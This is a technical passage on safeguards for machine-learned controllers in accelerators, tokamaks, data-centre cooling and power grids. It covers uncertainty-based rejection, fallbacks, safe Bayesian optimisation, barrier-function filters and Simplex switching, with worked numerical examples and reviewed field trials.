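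Instead of acting on a prediction or falling back, the controller can ask an operator. Suppose a check takes 12 seconds of beam time, and the operator catches 80% of mistakes, uses the one-minute fallback for those, and never rejects a good prediction. If p is the probability that the prediction is wrong, the average loss in minutes is 60p for acting, 0.2 + 12.8p for asking and 1 for falling back. Acting loses the least time when p is below about 1 in 240, and falling back loses the least when p is above 1 in 16. Between those values, the controller should ask. If the operator catches only 10% of mistakes, asking is never the best option.

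The controller should compare the threshold with the chance of crossing the limit, not with the uncertainty alone. Suppose a surrogate predicts that the beam will be 1 mm inside its limit, and that its errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.5 mm, the chance of crossing the limit is 2.3%, so the controller should reject the prediction. If it is 0.4 mm, the chance is 0.6% and the controller can act. A standard deviation of 0.5 mm would also be acceptable if the beam were predicted to be 2 mm inside the limit.

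Engineers who don't trust the bell curve can group held-out cases by score and count the mistakes in each group. They need about 180 cases without a mistake in a group to show that p is below 1 in 60 there, by the rule for failure-free trials.

In *A Novel Approach for Classification and Forecasting of Time Series*, Li, Zacharias and colleagues (2021) trained a network to forecast interlocks in the chain of proton accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institut that includes Injector 2. An interlock there loses the equivalent of 25 seconds of beam, according to *Forecasting Particle Accelerator Interruptions Using Logistic LASSO Regression* (2023). The proposed precaution, cutting the beam current by 10%, loses the equivalent of 6 seconds, according to Li and Adelmann's *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022). If the precaution always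 prevents the interlock, it saves beam time on average when the chance of an interlock is above 6/25, or 24%.

Few forecasts justified lowering the beam current. At the threshold that saved the most beam time, the network predicted 4.9% of interlocks and raised false alarms on 0.17% of normal samples. Preventing an interlock saves 19 seconds, so preventing 4.9% of them would save an average of 0.93 seconds per interlock. Li and colleagues estimate that false alarms reduce this saving to about 0.5 seconds. Even that figure assumes that a lower current would have prevented the predicted interlocks.

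### Plotting error against the fraction accepted

To see the effect of every threshold in one plot, engineers sort held-out cases by uncertainty, accept them one at a time starting with the most certain, and plot the error rate among accepted cases against the fraction accepted. The table shows four points on such a curve for 1,000 invented predictions, 40 of them wrong, with the same time losses of an hour and a minute.

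| Fraction accepted | Mistakes accepted | Error rate among all accepted cases | Error rate among cases added since the row above | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2% | – | 560 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.5% | 1% | 440 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.0% | 5% | 640 |
| 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 31% | 2,400 |

Accepting 80% of the predictions costs least. Accepting 90% adds 100 cases with an error rate of 5%, well above the 1 in 60 at which the fallback becomes cheaper, even though the error rate among all accepted cases is still only 1.0%. Engineers who look only at that average will accept too many predictions.

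The curve also shows whether the score is useful. Rejecting cases at random would leave the error rate at 4% regardless of the fraction accepted, while a perfect score would let the controller accept 96% of cases without a mistake. As with calibration, engineers should plot a separate curve for each operating regime.

### Fault prediction at the Spallation Neutron Source

Researchers at the Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) have worked for years on a model for deciding whether to hold back the next beam pulse. The SNS sends 60 proton pulses a second through a superconducting linear accelerator. A differential current monitor measures the beam current before and after this section and aborts the pulse if the two readings differ, because the missing particles must have struck something. The pulse before a fault passes this check, but its waveform often contains faint signs of the coming failure.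 A model that detected these signs could stop the beam one pulse earlier, before any particles are lost.

The monitor records about 120,000 current readings per pulse, of which the models use the 10,000 where the signs are clearest. A paired-comparison network, known as a Siamese network, takes two waveforms. Two identical copies of a network compress each waveform into a short list of numbers, and further layers turn the difference between the lists into a score s. The score should be 0 for two normal pulses and 1 if one of them came just before a fault. In the version that Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators*, the training penalty is

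5.2 × s² for two normal pulses, and (1 − s)² for a normal pulse and a pre-fault one.

A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.3 for a normal pair but only 0.25 for a pair with a pre-fault pulse, so training teaches the network to avoid false alarms even if it misses some faults.

Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses*, trained an earlier version that did not receive the beam settings. They used 4,000 pre-fault waveforms from March 2021 and paired each with 15 normal ones. The model caught over 60% of faults of the kind it had trained on, with false alarms on 0.05% of normal pulses. But the waveform changes whenever operators alter the beam settings, so a model trained on one configuration may not work on the next.

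Rajput and colleagues collected data from eight beam configurations and gave the network eight beam settings as an additional input. SNS operators and other experts put the highest acceptable false-alarm rate at 0.1%. The team trained each kind of model ten times and compared the models at that rate.

| Model | Faults caught | Range over ten trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with settings, which learns to reproduce normal pulses and flags those it reproduces badly | 19.5% | 13% to 21% |
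| Eight Siamese networks, one per configuration, without settings | 23.7% | 14% to 36% |
| One Siamese network for all configurations, with settings | 33.1% | 27% to 41% |

The improvement from 24% to 33% cannot be attributed to the settings alone, because the single network also trained on data from all eight configurations, while each of the others trained on data from only one. Training a single network on all the data without the settings would have separated the two effects. The two approaches caught the same share of faults in two of the eight configurations.

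### How many alarms are real

At 60 pulses a second, the model judges 216,000 pulses an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then means 216 false alarms an hour, or one every 17 seconds. Blokland and colleagues counted about 5 trips a day with beam loss in March 2021, and about 200 pulses a day that a brief cavity failure had cut short. If the model catches 33% of both kinds, a day brings

- 0.33 × 205 ≈ 68 true alarms, and
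- 24 × 216 = 5,184 false ones.

Only 1.3% of the alarms are then real, and about 1 in 3,100 warns of beam loss. Blokland and colleagues aimed for a stricter standard, detecting 50% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which would make 3.8% of alarms real. Their paper gives this share as 99.9%, which is correct only if faulty pulses are as common as normal ones, as they were in the test data.

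EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. Meeting that limit would require the model's false-alarm rate to be below 0.003%. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every five hours if false alarms on successive pulses were independent. They probably aren't, because a change in the beam that makes one normal pulse look faulty will usually affect the next one too. Waiting for another pulse also uses up the warning time.

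The SNS team therefore planned for the model to abort the beam automatically. An abort holds back four pulses, which takes 0.067 seconds, while a trip with beam loss takes about 39 seconds on average, including 30 to return to full power. Aborting therefore saves beam time on average if the chance of such a trip is above 0.067/39, or about 1 in 585. Only one in 3,100 of the model's alarms is a real beam-loss warning, which is below this threshold. The model would lose about 346 seconds of beam a day to false alarms and save about 64. At the stricter standard, it would lose 173 seconds and save 98.

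The case for the model therefore depends on rarer, more disruptive events. In July 2021, recovery from one trip with beam loss took about an hour, and operators then had to run cavities at lower fields. If the model met the stricter standard and also prevented one hour-long stop every 48 days, it would save as much beam time as it lost. It might also prevent some of the longer stops that follow shortened pulses. Together, such stops took 1.3% of beam time in March 2021, but the team had not analysed their causes.

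### Whether the SNS model has run online

In 2022, Blokland, Brown and colleagues ran their models on a duplicate of the current monitor, where a false alarm could not stop the beam. *Online Machine Learning Version of the SNS Differential Beam Current Monitor* reports that the models detected some errant pulses but were not good enough to trigger aborts. The models were trained on old data, and the normal pulses they used for comparison were also old. When operators deliberately switched from 60 pulses a second to one, the models misclassified the change as a fault.

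Schram, Rajput and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine Learning for Improved SNS Accelerator Health and Reliability* that by April 2023 the team had concluded it needed to update the models continually and include the beam settings. They also warn that success in analysis might not improve operations. A related model predicted 50% to 80% of failures in the high-voltage power supplies with a false alarm rate below 1%, but even that rate might be too high for use in the field.

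Adding the settings helps only with configurations like those in the training data. The 2023 study covered eight configurations, but *Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2025) reports 31 combinations of settings in SNS data from October 2024 alone. It also reports that staff periodically update a deployed model with new data and are still assessing its performance. *Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators*, by the same group, reports that SNS models work well offline and over short periods but degrade significantly in deployment. *Machine learning at the Spallation Neutron Source accelerator and target* (Ray, Kasparian and colleagues, 2025) still describes preventing errant pulses as an ongoing effort. The model has run online, but none of these papers reports it aborting the beam in routine operation.

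### A rejection score for fusion plasmas

A tokamak holds hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Vertically stretched plasmas perform better but are unstable. If the plasma moves slightly up or down, the displacement grows until the plasma hits the wall, unless control coils push it back. In the simplest model, a displacement x₀ becomes x₀e^(γt) after t seconds, where γ is the growth rate. Given γ, a controller can calculate how close it is to losing control.

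A detailed solver takes about three minutes to calculate γ, the growth rate of a plasma's vertical instability. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, published in August 2026, presents a surrogate that takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core. An MIT-led team trained it on 10,162 plasmas from Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak that closed in 2016, and 8,734 simulated plasmas for SPARC, a larger machine that had not yet run. The team estimated uncertainty from the spread of five networks' predictions.

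The surrogate's average error was 3.1 per second in the least uncertain quarter of test cases and 18.3 in the most uncertain quarter. The average over the combined test set was 8.7. If the quarters come from that set, rejecting the most uncertain one would reduce the average error to about 5.5. These errors are measured against the solver's answers, not against a real plasma.

To get an out-of-distribution score, the team divided each prediction's uncertainty by the average uncertainty on validation data. They proposed three levels of response:

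- Below 1.5, the control system uses the prediction.
- From 1.5 to 2.5, it also monitors the plasma more closely.
- At 2.5 or above, it acts conservatively, relies on an independent monitor or, if time permits, runs the solver.

The team calls these thresholds empirical and did not derive them from costs. When they used the surrogate as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second, it missed 5.8% of the fast-growing SPARC cases. Most of the misses had high scores, but 11% scored below 1.8, well short of 2.5. About 1 fast-growing plasma in 160 would therefore go undetected with a score that low. For this reason, the team says the surrogate can't be the only safety barrier.

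A score threshold can also reject too many predictions to be practical. When the team trained the surrogate only on C-Mod and tested it on SPARC cases with similar plasma parameters, 67% scored above 2, compared with 12% after training on both machines. The high scores were justified, because the average error was more than twice as large, but a controller that rejected two-thirds of its predictions would run mostly on its fallback.

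All of these tests were offline, so the scheme has not been tested on a live device. The team wants others to check the solver against experiments before anyone deploys the surrogate.

### Comparing fallbacks

| Fallback | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Slow processes that stay stable without correction | The plant or its surroundings change while the setting does not |
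| Return to the conventional controller | Regimes in which engineers have tested it | A sudden jump at the handover |
| Run a slower simulation | Planning and other decisions that can wait | The answer comes too late |
| Call an operator | Rare problems that develop slowly | Too little time, or too many calls |
| Stop | Most accelerators | Lost running time, or a blackout on a grid |

Holding the last setting is the simplest fallback and often a good one. The interlock that the PSI team added to Injector 2 did roughly this when it restored the last valid settings. But holding a setting is unsafe if the process is unstable or its surroundings change quickly. An uncorrected plasma displacement that grows exponentially at a rate of 100 per second goes from 1 mm to 10 mm in ln(10)/100 seconds, or 23 milliseconds. If demand on a grid rises by 20 MW a minute and the generators stay at their last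 setpoints, supply is 100 MW short after five minutes unless reserves make up the difference. At the Fermilab Booster, freezing the magnet correction would resemble switching off the regulator, which can greatly increase the error.

The conventional controller is usually the best fallback for a process that needs constant correction, but engineers have to prepare the handover. Suppose the learned controller has added 3 amperes to a magnet's current to cancel a disturbance. A PID controller that takes over with its integral term at zero removes those 3 amperes at once, and the beam jumps. If the PID controller has been running in the background, its output had no effect on the error, so its integral term may have grown without limit. The software should set the integral term at the moment of the switch so that the PID controller's first output equals the setting already in place.

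A slower simulation can serve as the fallback when a decision can wait, as with the suspect cases that GENCO's developers would pass to a classical solver. In a tokamak, the three-minute solver is far too slow. A simpler model that treats the plasma as a rigid body takes only 1.2 milliseconds, but its average error is 31.7 per second, compared with 5.4 for the surrogate on the same cases. It also underestimates growth in the most unstable plasmas, where a correct answer is most important for control. The MIT-led team therefore recommends the rigid model only as a cross-check. Engineers should test any fallback on the cases that the learned model rejects, since these are often difficult for other methods too.

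Operators can help when they have enough warning of a fault. Li and Adelmann describe a method at the Advanced Photon Source that looks for unusual power-supply temperatures and warned of cooling-valve faults up to 30 minutes ahead. At the Paul Scherrer Institut, the signals differed significantly from normal only in the last 0.4 seconds before an interlock, which leaves no time to call an operator.

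Stopping is safe at most accelerators but not on a grid, and a tokamak can suffer damage if its plasma ends abruptly.

### Discarding actions in data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system rejected individual actions rather than handing over control each time it was unsure of a prediction. From 2016, a learned model recommended settings to operators. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that the system had begun to apply settings itself. Every five minutes, it used sensor readings to predict the effect of many combinations of settings on energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and chose the best of the rest. Discarding them first made the optimiser less likely to pick a setting only because the model had overestimated its benefit.

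The local control system then checked the chosen action against limits the operators had set. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its conventional rules. This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures change over minutes, which gives the conventional rules time to take effect.

Energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% within months. In 2022, Google and DeepMind reported savings of about 9% and 13% in trials of a related learned controller at two commercial sites with the equipment maker Trane. This is a better operating record than most learned controllers have, but it covers only energy use, so it does not show how many harmful actions the confidence test prevented or how many good ones it discarded.

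### Deadlines and switching back and forth

Computing the uncertainty also takes time. Running the tokamak surrogate's five networks one after another on a single core takes about 176 milliseconds, longer than the 50 to 100 milliseconds of many current control cycles. On a graphics processor, it takes about 6 milliseconds. At the SNS, the computer has 12.6 milliseconds free between pulses, and the Siamese network needs about 2, or 4 with an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty estimate is not ready by the deadline, the controller should treat the prediction as rejected. The deadline has to leave enough time for the fallback to work, so some controllers switch to the fallback before the plant can reach a state the fallback could not recover from.

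A score that fluctuates around the threshold can make the plant switch repeatedly between two controllers. This can be dangerous even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose every switch doubles the error in beam position, and the error then halves every 10 seconds. Switching every 5 seconds multiplies the error by 2 × 0.71 = 1.4 each time, until the beam hits the pipe. Switching every 20 seconds instead halves the error each time.

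Engineers can prevent frequent switching between the learned controller and the fallback by using two thresholds and a minimum waiting time. For example, the plant might switch to the fallback when the score rises above 2.5, and return to the learned controller only after the score has stayed below 1.5 for 20 seconds. The switch to the fallback should be immediate, because a delay would leave a suspect controller running the plant. If the plant still switches often, it should stay on the fallback until an operator has found the cause.

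## Keeping control actions within safe limits

A fallback helps only if something flags the prediction as unreliable. A prediction can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low, so engineers limit control actions regardless of that estimate.

### Limits on range and speed

The simplest limits are a permitted range for each setting and a maximum change per step. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimiser on a linear accelerator at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The optimiser could change an RF phase by at most 0.05 degrees per step within a range of 1 degree, and an RF amplitude by at most 0.02% per step within a range of 0.25%. The earlier simulations had let the phase vary by up to 3 degrees either way and the amplitude by up to 3% either way.

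Small steps give the machine's own feedback loops time to follow. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022), an optimiser without a step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish, because the feedback loops needed longer to settle after each large move. But an optimiser with a step limit can still reach a bad setting, only more slowly. Leon and colleagues' optimiser paused for three seconds after each step and could cross the whole 1-degree range in 20 steps, or about a minute.

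Limits on single settings also work poorly for combinations of settings. In the earlier example, two corrector magnets can each move the beam by 2 mm, and the pipe leaves 3 mm of room. Engineers could make every combination safe by limiting each magnet to 1.5 mm. However, the possible pairs of movements form a square of 16 mm², of which 15 mm² is safe, and the tighter limits allow only 9 mm². For example, they rule out using one magnet to move the beam by +2 mm and the other to move it by −2 mm, which leaves the beam where it was. With ten such magnets, each could move the beam by only 0.3 mm. A limit on the sum of the movements would allow every safe combination.

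Engineers can write down a limit on the sum because they know how the movements add up. They seldom know how the movements combine to affect beam loss. Roussel, Edelen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable settings is often unknown before tuning starts, so the optimiser has to learn it on the machine. They consider occasional violations tolerable when beam power is low or the limit concerns only beam quality.

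### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation models only the result that operators want to improve. The safe version also models every quantity that has a limit. The method that Kirschner and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Start from a setting known to be safe, and measure the objective and every limited quantity. For a reading z with limit L, the constraint value is g = (z − L)/L. A reading of 60 against a limit of 100 gives −0.4, and a positive value is a violation.
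2. Fit a Gaussian process to the objective and another to each constraint.
3. For each candidate setting, compute an upper confidence bound on every constraint, μ + βσ, where μ is the prediction, σ its standard deviation and β a number the engineers choose.
4. Keep only the candidates for which every bound is at or below −τ, where τ is a safety margin.
5. Among these, try the setting with the highest upper bound on the objective, or a setting at the edge of the safe region if the constraints there are more uncertain.
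6. Measure the result, refit the models and repeat.

Their standard choices were β = 1 and τ = 0.1. Three invented candidates show the effect:

| Candidate | Predicted constraint μ | σ | Upper bound | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.35 | 0.15 | −0.20 | Yes |
| B | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.13 | Yes |
| C | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | No |

The method rejects C because the prediction is too uncertain, even though C's predicted loss is lower than B's. Where there is no data, the prediction is 0 and σ is 1, so the method treats unexplored settings as unsafe.

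A β of 1 is not very cautious, because the true value lies above such a bound 16% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. The margin τ therefore provides much of the protection. Even with this margin, a setting exactly at the threshold with a σ of 0.1 would break its limit 2.3% of the time, and a machine with hundreds of limits has many chances to break one.

Searching many settings at once takes a lot of computation, so the method alternates between two simpler searches. With d settings, it first makes 2d trials close to the best combination found so far, then ten along the line expected to give the most improvement. The step-limited version restricts the combined movement of all settings to 10% of the normalised range per step. If the limit applied to each of 16 magnets separately, the combined movement could reach √16 × 10% = 40%.

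### The trials at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on PSI's High Intensity Proton Accelerator, which includes Injector 2 and delivers a beam of about 1.3 megawatts. The objective was a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings. The constraints came from 224 signals that can stop the beam, and where a signal had a separate warning level, the team used that level as the limit.

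The team first ran trials at 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current, with five focusing magnets deliberately set badly. None of the safe versions tripped an interlock. Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that does not account for the limits, broke limits at steps 2 to 4 and tripped the beam at step 12. Bayesian optimisation without constraints tripped it at step 19. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, broke a limit once but did not trip the beam, and it reached the same low losses as the safe versions.

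The team then tuned 16 magnets at the full production current of about 1,930 microamperes, starting from normal settings. The step-limited safe version completed two runs without a trip. CMA-ES and another safe version, which adjusted one magnet at a time, both tripped the beam.

These full-current runs used an earlier configuration with no safety margin. To save computing time, it also merged the 224 limits into one constraint, the largest of the normalised readings. As a magnet's current rises, one monitor's reading may fall while another's climbs, so the largest reading can fall and then abruptly rise once the second monitor's reading exceeds the first's. A smooth model fitted to the falling part predicts a further fall. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that this kind of error, or noise in a reading close to its limit, caused the safe version's trip.

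The trials support the safe method only weakly, because most results come from one run of each method. Two runs without a trip at full current are consistent with a trip rate as high as 78%. The evidence against the unconstrained methods is stronger, because three of them exceeded limits at low current, where the margins are wider.

At SwissFEL, PSI's free-electron laser, the team adjusted target beam positions to increase the energy of the light pulses. The paper's text puts the number of settings at 10, but a figure caption puts it at 24. No method, including CMA-ES, caused measurable losses, so the trial could not show whether the constraints worked. The step-limited version reached about the same pulse energy as the others but kept it steadier during tuning, which matters if users are running experiments at the same time.

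### When an unsafe setting looks safe

The size of the region that the method considers safe depends on the Gaussian process's length scale ℓ, the distance over which engineers expect a reading to change. Suppose that a magnet's range is 4 amperes wide and that the constraint value at the present setting is −0.8. At a distance d from that setting, the similarity to the measured point is c = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and the upper bound with β = 1 is

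−0.8c + √(1 − c²).

This stays at or below −0.1 as long as d is less than 0.62ℓ. Suppose the true loss crosses its limit 0.8 amperes away.

| Length scale ℓ | Distance the method considers safe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 A | 0.25 A | Safe but slow |
| 0.8 A | 0.49 A | Safe |
| 2.0 A | 1.23 A | The method may try a setting that breaks the limit |

All three rows use the same measurement and differ only in the engineers' assumption. Nothing in the calculation shows that 2 amperes is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues show the same failure on an artificial example, using length scales of 10%, 20% and 50% of the range. With the 50% length scale, the first prediction marks an unsafe setting as safe, and the method then tries it.

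Limiting the step size reduces the danger. If the magnet current can change by only 0.4 amperes at a time, the next reading will show the loss rising before it reaches its limit, unless it rises very suddenly. Kirschner and colleagues also plot the predicted safe region for operators after the first measurement, so someone who knows the machine can object before the method explores further.

The theoretical guarantee for these methods depends on a similar assumption, that engineers have an upper bound on the RKHS norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers cannot derive such a bound from what they normally know about a plant. In its experiments, setting the bound too low led to violations, while a very high bound can leave the method unable to classify any new setting as safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian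 optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound.

One alternative assumes only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. If the measured loss is 60, the measurement can be wrong by 2, and the loss can rise by at most 20 per ampere, then the magnet current can change by (100 − 62)/20 = 1.9 amperes before the loss could reach 100. Engineers can often judge a maximum slope from physics or past measurements. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves safety for the resulting method. Both approaches still need an assumption, because no set of measurements can rule out a sharp rise between two measured points.

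### Accelerator trials since 2022

Later tests have relied more on simple limits. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026) used a digital twin to set the focusing at TRIUMF in Vancouver and left only the steering to Bayesian optimisation. The system worked within device ranges, limits on the speed of change and loss interlocks. It needed a sixth to a quarter as many trials as optimising focusing and steering together, and having fewer free settings made the safeguards easier to enforce.

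At SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, a badly chosen injection setting can raise the background radiation enough to abort the beam. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a search that starts in a small region and gradually widens it in directions that improve injection. The search is meant to keep the background below a threshold.

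The November 2026 trial by Leon and colleagues used hard step limits but no explicit limit on beam loss. Bayesian optimisation first adjusted seven RF settings. Extremum seeking then took over, varying each setting slightly at its own frequency and following the changes that improved the result. Losses fell by about 25%, but there was time for only one run in each configuration.

Ten simulated runs of an accelerator with fluctuating drift tested a hard limit on step size against a softer rule that only favoured small steps. In the worst 1% of cases, 75.1% of particles reached the end of the accelerator with the hard limit and 69.1% with the soft rule, which was worse than the 73.9% when the settings were left alone. With steady drift, the two rules performed about equally.

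### A filter that uses up the margin gradually

Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings, whereas a safety filter can work with any controller, including a reinforcement-learning policy, because it checks each proposed action and changes unsafe ones. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the safety limit. The filter lets each step reduce h by at most a fixed fraction of its current value.

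Suppose that the limit is 100, the present value is 90 and each step may use 30% of the remaining margin. The margin is 10, so at least 7 must remain and the next value may be at most 93. The step after that may reach 95.1, then 96.6. After n steps the value is at most

100 − 10 × 0.7ⁿ,

which never reaches 100. A smaller share makes the approach slower and leaves more time to react.

The filter needs a model to predict the next value. If the model can be wrong by up to 2, the planned value must be at most 91 to keep the actual value at or below 93. The plant then stays below 100 even if the error is always 2 in the unfavourable direction.

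If the error is really 5, the guarantee fails quickly. Suppose the controller always asks for as much as the filter permits:

| Step | Highest planned value | Actual value | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 91 | 96 | 4 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 100.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 98.1 | 103.1 | −3.1 |

At the second step, the filter commands a decrease from 96 to 95.2, but the actual value rises past the limit. If the error persists, the value levels off at 110. The final overshoot equals the part of the error that the filter doesn't allow for, divided by the permitted share, here 3/0.3 = 10. If the error were 3 and the filter allowed for 2, the value would level off at 103.3. Engineers who doubt their error bound can set the filter's limit below the real one. They should also log the difference between planned and actual values, which in this example would reveal the fault at the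 first step.

A filter can also handle combinations of settings. Suppose the value rises by 3 for each ampere in one magnet and by 4 for each ampere in another, and a controller proposes raising them by 1 and 2 amperes. The value would rise by 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, to 101, but only 3 is allowed. The smallest change that removes the excess of 8 reduces the two increases by

8 × 3/(3² + 4²) = 0.96 and 8 × 4/(3² + 4²) = 1.28 amperes.

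The filter therefore passes increases of 0.04 and 0.72 amperes, which raise the value by exactly 3. It leaves a proposal unchanged if the rise is small enough.

Williams, Scheinker and colleagues tested such a filter on the real Los Alamos accelerator in *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* (2023). Their software adjusted three steering magnets near the beam source to send as much beam as possible downstream, while keeping the current that struck a collimator (a block that trims the edge of the beam) below about 0.5 milliamperes. They had no model of the beam's response, so the software estimated the slopes by varying the magnet settings slightly.

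The team started the algorithm from bad magnet settings. It restored the downstream beam to 1.8 milliamperes and brought the collimator current down to about its limit. This is evidence that the filter can bring a machine back from an unsafe state, but weaker evidence that it keeps a safe machine safe, because the run started outside the limit. The algorithm also used averages of ten readings, which could hide a brief violation.

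Williams and colleagues prove that the safety margin shrinks no faster than a set rate, apart from an error that engineers can make small by tuning the algorithm's constants. They call this property practical safety. For catastrophic failures, they still rely on a separate system that shuts off the beam.

### Switching to a backup controller in time

Engineers can hand control to a trusted backup instead of correcting individual actions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller runs the plant, a monitor tracks the plant's state, and a backup takes over when the monitor's switching condition is met.

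The monitor must switch to the backup before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose the power on a line with a limit of 100 MW is rising by 4 MW per second, and the backup can reduce that rate by 2 MW per second every second. Stopping the rise takes two seconds, during which the power increases by another 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 MW. If the monitor switches at 97 MW, the power peaks at 101 MW.

The monitor also has to allow for what the learned controller might do before the next check. Let x be the power, v its rate of rise, T the time between checks, a the most by which the learned controller can speed up the rise each second, and b the rate at which the backup can slow it. The learned controller may continue only if

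x + vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ 100.

With T = 0.5 seconds and a = b = 2, the power could rise by 2.25 MW before the next check and by another 6.25 MW while the backup stops the rise. The system must therefore switch to the backup by 91.5 MW. If the power were steady, the same rule would let the learned controller continue up to 99.5 MW. A fixed alarm level would trigger the switch too late when the power is rising or needlessly early when it is steady.

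*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the condition for switching to the backup controller from a proof about that controller. A barrier certificate is a function that defines a set of states from which the backup provably keeps the plant safe. The software uses the certificate to calculate whether the plant could leave that set before the next check. The researchers tested the method on a microgrid, a small grid that can run separately from the main one, with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. In a detailed real-time simulator, the microgrid stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller. The proof covers the equations that describe the microgrid, so a real one would need evidence that it behaves as those equations predict.

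Some good backup controllers are too complicated to prove safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues replace the proof with a check at each step. A monitor simulates the learned controller's next action followed by a recovery by the backup. If the whole sequence is safe, the action goes ahead and the monitor stores the recovery plan. If not, the plant follows the last stored plan. In simulations of groups of F-16 aircraft, this prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The check has to finish within one control step, and its prediction has to be correct.

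### Filters on the grid

Batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles often have controllers that the local grid operator did not design and may not be allowed to inspect. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes safety filters, which power engineers often call operating envelopes, as a way to connect such devices without verifying each controller. The operator sets limits on how much power a device or group of devices may send or draw under present conditions, and a filter enforces those limits.

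Calculating the envelope requires information that an aggregator, a company that controls many customers' devices together, may want to keep private, such as its strategy. The operator may not want to model every customer's thermostat. Some proposed methods avoid both problems by giving the aggregator a set of power levels that are safe for the network and letting it manage the devices within them. Others add rules for sharing the available capacity fairly among several aggregators.

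Papalia and colleagues raise an important open question about whether filters prevent devices from providing services that the wider grid depends on. When a large generator fails, the grid's frequency drops, and batteries can help by raising their output within seconds. Suppose a battery's operator has promised 5 MW, but on a sunny afternoon the local line can take only 3 MW more. The filter correctly limits the battery to 3 MW to protect the line. If 100 batteries are in the same position, the grid operator receives 300 MW instead of the 500 MW it planned for. The shortfall affects many batteries at once because solar power loads their lines at the same time.

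A filter can also delay the response even when there is enough capacity. If the battery may export 5 MW but can use only 30% of its remaining margin each second, it reaches 1.5 MW after one second and 4.2 MW after five. It could not provide a service that requires full output within a second. Engineers can allow a larger share of the margin per step, but this leaves less time to correct for errors in the model. Until there is better evidence, grid operators should count only the output that a device can deliver with its filter active. The question is urgent because operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering these methods.

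### Penalties, resets and clipping

In his November 2026 survey, Anzalone finds that accelerator deployments of reinforcement learning use none of these formal methods. They rely on penalties in the reward, resets after a violation, and clipping, which limits each action to a permitted size, but none of these three techniques provides a formal safety guarantee. Safe Bayesian optimisation and the filter at Los Alamos do not contradict this finding, because neither involves a reinforcement-learning policy.

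A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. If a risky action adds 1 point to the reward and a violation subtracts 100, taking the risk raises the average reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. At Injector 2, Haj Tahar and colleagues included a strong penalty for beam-loss events in the reward, but one training session tripped the interlocks 51 times.

Choosing the penalty's size is also difficult. Williams and colleagues compared penalties with their filter in a simulation of six focusing magnets. The aim was to make the beam small while keeping losses to no more than about 20%. Without a penalty, losses ended at around 30%. Some penalties allowed too much loss, and others left the beam too large. One value worked about as well as the filter, but they found it by trial and error, which could lose beam on a real machine. The filter kept losses close to the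 limit with every constant they tried.

A reset ends the attempt after the policy has crossed a limit, so it shortens a violation but does not prevent one. According to Anzalone, the first policies trained directly on CERN's accelerators learned their limits through such resets. Clipping acts before a violation, but it usually restricts each setting separately and so misses dangerous combinations.

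Anzalone recommends formal methods, including constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the expected total of a chosen quantity, such as beam-loss events, below a set limit. This guarantee covers only the average, so a policy can meet a limit of 0.01 beam-loss events per attempt and still lose the beam once in 100 attempts. Barrier functions apply at every step, but their guarantee depends on how well engineers know the plant's response, and Anzalone notes that this knowledge is only approximate for real machines. The practical difference between a formal method and careful clipping may therefore be smaller than readers would expect from the word "guarantee".

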